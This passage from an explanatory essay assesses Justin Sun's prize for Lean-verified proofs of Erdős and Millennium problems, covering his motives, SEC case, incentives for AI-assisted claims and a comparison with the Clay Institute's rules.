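肖 summarizes an essay in which Sun explains why he set up the prize. Blockchains rest on cryptography and mathematics, so Sun argues that his wealth came from mathematics and should go back to it. He was also struck by this year's Fields Medals, the best-known awards for mathematicians under 40. Two of the winners, Hong Wang and Yu Deng, were in his year at Peking University. As a history graduate, he could hardly prove theorems himself, so he describes his part as making sure that those who prove them are rewarded.

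The prize takes no nominations, so a winner needs no influential supporters. One recipient, van Doorn, never finished his master's degree and works outside academia. But the organizers still choose the problems, and a committee sets the reward in four of the five tiers. Listing a problem that already has a proof amounts to choosing a winner. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September. Eight days later, the prize named that result for a $1 million award.

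Paying for formalization is the best part of the design. Formalizing a known theorem usually earns little credit because the theorem isn't new. The November award for the Poincaré conjecture went to this kind of work, and plenty of it remains, even among the Erdős problems. Even 肖, who is skeptical of the prize, accepts that rewarding machine-checked proofs is more than packaging, because the reliability of AI's proofs matters more as AI gets better at mathematics. One weakness is that the formalizer's share is always 30%, whether the job took an afternoon or took a team weeks.

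Sun's prize also has more open procedures than its best-known rival. The instructions for claims are on GitHub, the prize announces awards publicly, and anyone can look up a blockchain transfer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) keeps deliberations confidential for fifty years unless the institute's boards agree to release them, and gives nobody the right to an explanation of a decision. But the open procedures of Sun's prize are of limited use until it publishes the transactions.

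A complete Lean proof qualifies for the prize whether a person or a model wrote it. But a model can't pass an identity check or receive money, so a person or company has to claim the award.

### What Sun gets out of it

肖's main criticism is that Sun is buying publicity cheaply. The prize is named after him, and his portrait is on the front of the medal, which is reportedly copper plated with six grams of pure gold. Sun defends the name by saying that people remember a name longer once it belongs to a prize, citing the Nobel Prize, the Fields Medal and the Turing Award.

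These precedents only partly support him, because neither Alfred Nobel nor Alan Turing was alive to use the attention to promote a business. Nobel's portrait is on the Nobel medals too, but he founded the prizes in his will. Computer scientists first gave the Turing Award twelve years after Turing died.

Sun has often used spending to make news. He paid $4.56 million at auction for a lunch with the investor Warren Buffett and $28 million for a trip to space. 肖 suggests that $1 million for headlines about filling a gap left by Nobel may be inexpensive marketing by comparison, especially since it also advertises TRON.

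The best reply is that a mathematician can use the money whatever Sun's motives are. The total could also be much higher than $1 million. The prize has announced at least three rewards of that size, one for the Navier–Stokes result and two related to the Riemann hypothesis, plus dozens of smaller ones. But this reply holds only if people claim the money, since an unclaimed reward costs Sun nothing and still gets him into the news.

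That makes it matter more that the prize names winners who never applied. 肖 raises this point by asking why nobody had collected OpenAI's $1 million. Other prizes also do this: Nobel laureates don't apply, and Clay accepts no direct submissions. But "awarded" can suggest that OpenAI had accepted the prize, when it had not responded. The prize could avoid this by always marking such results as unclaimed.

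The objection about TRON is weaker. Recipients have to accept cryptocurrency, but they can choose to be paid over Ethereum, so nobody has to use Sun's blockchain. A few dozen payments would hardly matter to TRON's business. TRON benefits instead from being associated with serious mathematics.

### Sun's legal record

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Sun and three of his companies in March 2023, alleging that they had sold two crypto tokens, TRX and BTT, without the required registration (SEC, 2023). It also accused them of fraudulently manipulating the market for TRX through wash trading, in which someone trades an asset with themselves to make the market look busier than it is.

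On 5 March 2026, the SEC moved to end the case. It proposed to settle the wash-trading claims against one company, Rainberry, and to dismiss all the remaining claims, according to its notice, *Justin Sun, Tron Foundation Limited, BitTorrent Foundation Ltd., Rainberry, Inc* (2026). The settlement needed a federal court's approval. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Ends Case Against Crypto Billionaire Justin Sun* (2026) reports that a company affiliated with Sun was to pay $10 million, and describes the decision as one of several SEC moves to resolve crypto cases from the Biden years.

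The settlement covers a less serious violation than the SEC first alleged. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for March 2026* (2026) that some of the original charges required proof of intent or something close to it, while the remaining one requires only negligence. The settlement does not resolve whether there was deliberate fraud.

Sun has also brought a fraud case himself. CBS News' *Crypto billionaire Justin Sun sues Trump family's World Liberty Financial, alleging fraud* reports his allegation that the company froze tokens he had bought, worth as much as $1 billion.

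The SEC's allegations are a reason to want confirmation of payment from someone other than Sun's own office. But neither case concerns the prize, and the allegations are not evidence that he won't pay the mathematicians.

### Quick claims and large companies

Paying by the problem could reward people for running AI models over a long list of problems and claiming whatever comes out, though 肖 does not discuss how the rules might change what mathematicians do. GPT-6 Astra once disproved Erdős problem #74 for $47, so even a small reward could make such an attempt profitable.

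This is less attractive once you count the failures. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, which used problems chosen to be hard, each success cost about $44,000 on average. Someone who wanted to make money from the list would do better to look for easy problems, or for formal statements that are weaker than Erdős intended.

The Lean requirement keeps out invalid proofs, but it doesn't stop people from pursuing easy results for the money. The committee's discretion makes the prize less predictable, but it also lets the committee prevent this by setting a low reward for an easy result.

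The prize also depends on who was first, which gives solvers a reason to keep a promising idea to themselves until they have a complete Lean proof. With #1196, by contrast, open discussion of Price's proof led to a joint paper. Competition for money could make such collaboration rarer, although Erdős's rewards also went to the first solver, and he was famous for collaborating.

AI companies could also take most of the money, because they can outspend everyone else. This concern, too, follows from the rules rather than from any published criticism. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and several mathematicians coordinated the work but did not contribute as specialists in the subject. Daily Baltic gives an estimate of at least $10 million for the computing and electricity, and few university departments could pay for anything similar.

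But a $1 million reward would cover at most a tenth of that cost, so it gives a company little reason to take on such a problem. The companies may be more likely to leave Sun's largest rewards unclaimed, as OpenAI plans to do with Clay's, than to collect them. The Erdős problems are within reach of far more people. None of the three recipients named in October works for an AI company, though they relied on AI companies' models.

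If companies do leave the money, Sun could offer it to someone else, as Clay did with Perelman's $1 million.

### Few mathematicians have commented

Few mathematicians have commented publicly on the prize. 肖 quotes none. 中金在线 mentions Andrew Sutherland's check of the Riemann proof but reports no opinion from him on the prize. There is no widely reported comment from Bloom, or from van Doorn, Li and Tang, who would know best how the process worked and whether the money arrived.

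Sun's comparison with the Nobel Prize has no visible support from mathematicians, whose opinion would matter most because prizes in mathematics get much of their standing from the mathematicians who choose the winners and those who accept. Mathematicians' silence doesn't imply disapproval, since the prize is new and they have had larger events to discuss this autumn.

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "a moment of enormous historic significance" and expects the path to human understanding to be arduous. The statement does not mention Sun. The institute concedes that it wrote its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but defends the "unhurried nature" of the process.

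### A slower design

Clay's rules, which date from 2018, differ from Sun's at almost every stage.

| | Justin Sun Prize | Millennium Prizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems | 1,022 at the start | 7 |
| Reward | $1 million in the top tier, otherwise up to a committee | $1 million each |
| Required proof | A complete proof in Lean | A published solution, normally in a refereed journal |
| Waiting period | None reported | At least two years after publication |
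| Judgment | Lean checks the logic, and the prize reviews credit and eligibility | General acceptance by mathematicians, then a committee with at least two experts in the area |
| Division | 70% for solving, 30% for formalizing | At Clay's discretion, possibly with a share for earlier work |

Clay's two-year wait for the Riemann hypothesis has not begun, because Alpöge has published no paper. If a journal published one in January 2027, Clay could not pay before January 2029. Clay can relax its requirements for the journal if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. The Lean checks should make that advice easy to give, but the exception doesn't shorten the wait.

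Prizes have traditionally waited largely because a long proof may contain an error nobody has noticed yet. Checking a proof in Lean now removes most of that risk in days. But the delay also gives mathematicians time to understand a proof. Clay judges whether they have accepted it by looking at the articles, books and conferences that independent researchers have devoted to it, which also help to explain it. Sun's prize does not wait for such work to appear.

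Time also helps in deciding who deserves credit, though it guarantees nothing. Clay awarded its prize for the Poincaré conjecture more than seven years after Perelman's first paper, and he still refused it. According to Daily Baltic, he objected that Clay had not also honored Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. Clay's current rules call for special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and allow the institute to include their authors in the award. Sun's 70/30 split has no obvious share for those earlier authors. Lichtman's years of work on primitive sets, for instance, would earn him nothing for #1196 unless he counted as one of the problem's solvers.

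Clay also has a rule for counterexamples that rely on a flaw in a problem's wording. If the problem survives reformulation or the removal of a special case, the institute may give the author a small award from other funds and keep the $1 million prize on offer. That would be a sensible way to treat the disproof of #123 with a, b and c all equal to 1. 肖 describes no such rule for Sun's prize, so the reviewers would have to decide what such a disproof was worth.

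Sun could not just copy Clay's process, however. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a plausible solution to one of its problems "effectively unmissable", because so many mathematicians care about them. Most of the 1,022 problems on Sun's list will never get that kind of attention. A correct solution to #469, for example, might never achieve general acceptance in Clay's sense, and then its author would never be paid. For such problems, a check in Lean followed by a careful search for earlier solutions is a reasonable substitute. It works less well for the Riemann hypothesis, because hundreds of mathematicians will study the proof anyway and payment of the $1 million could wait until they understand it.
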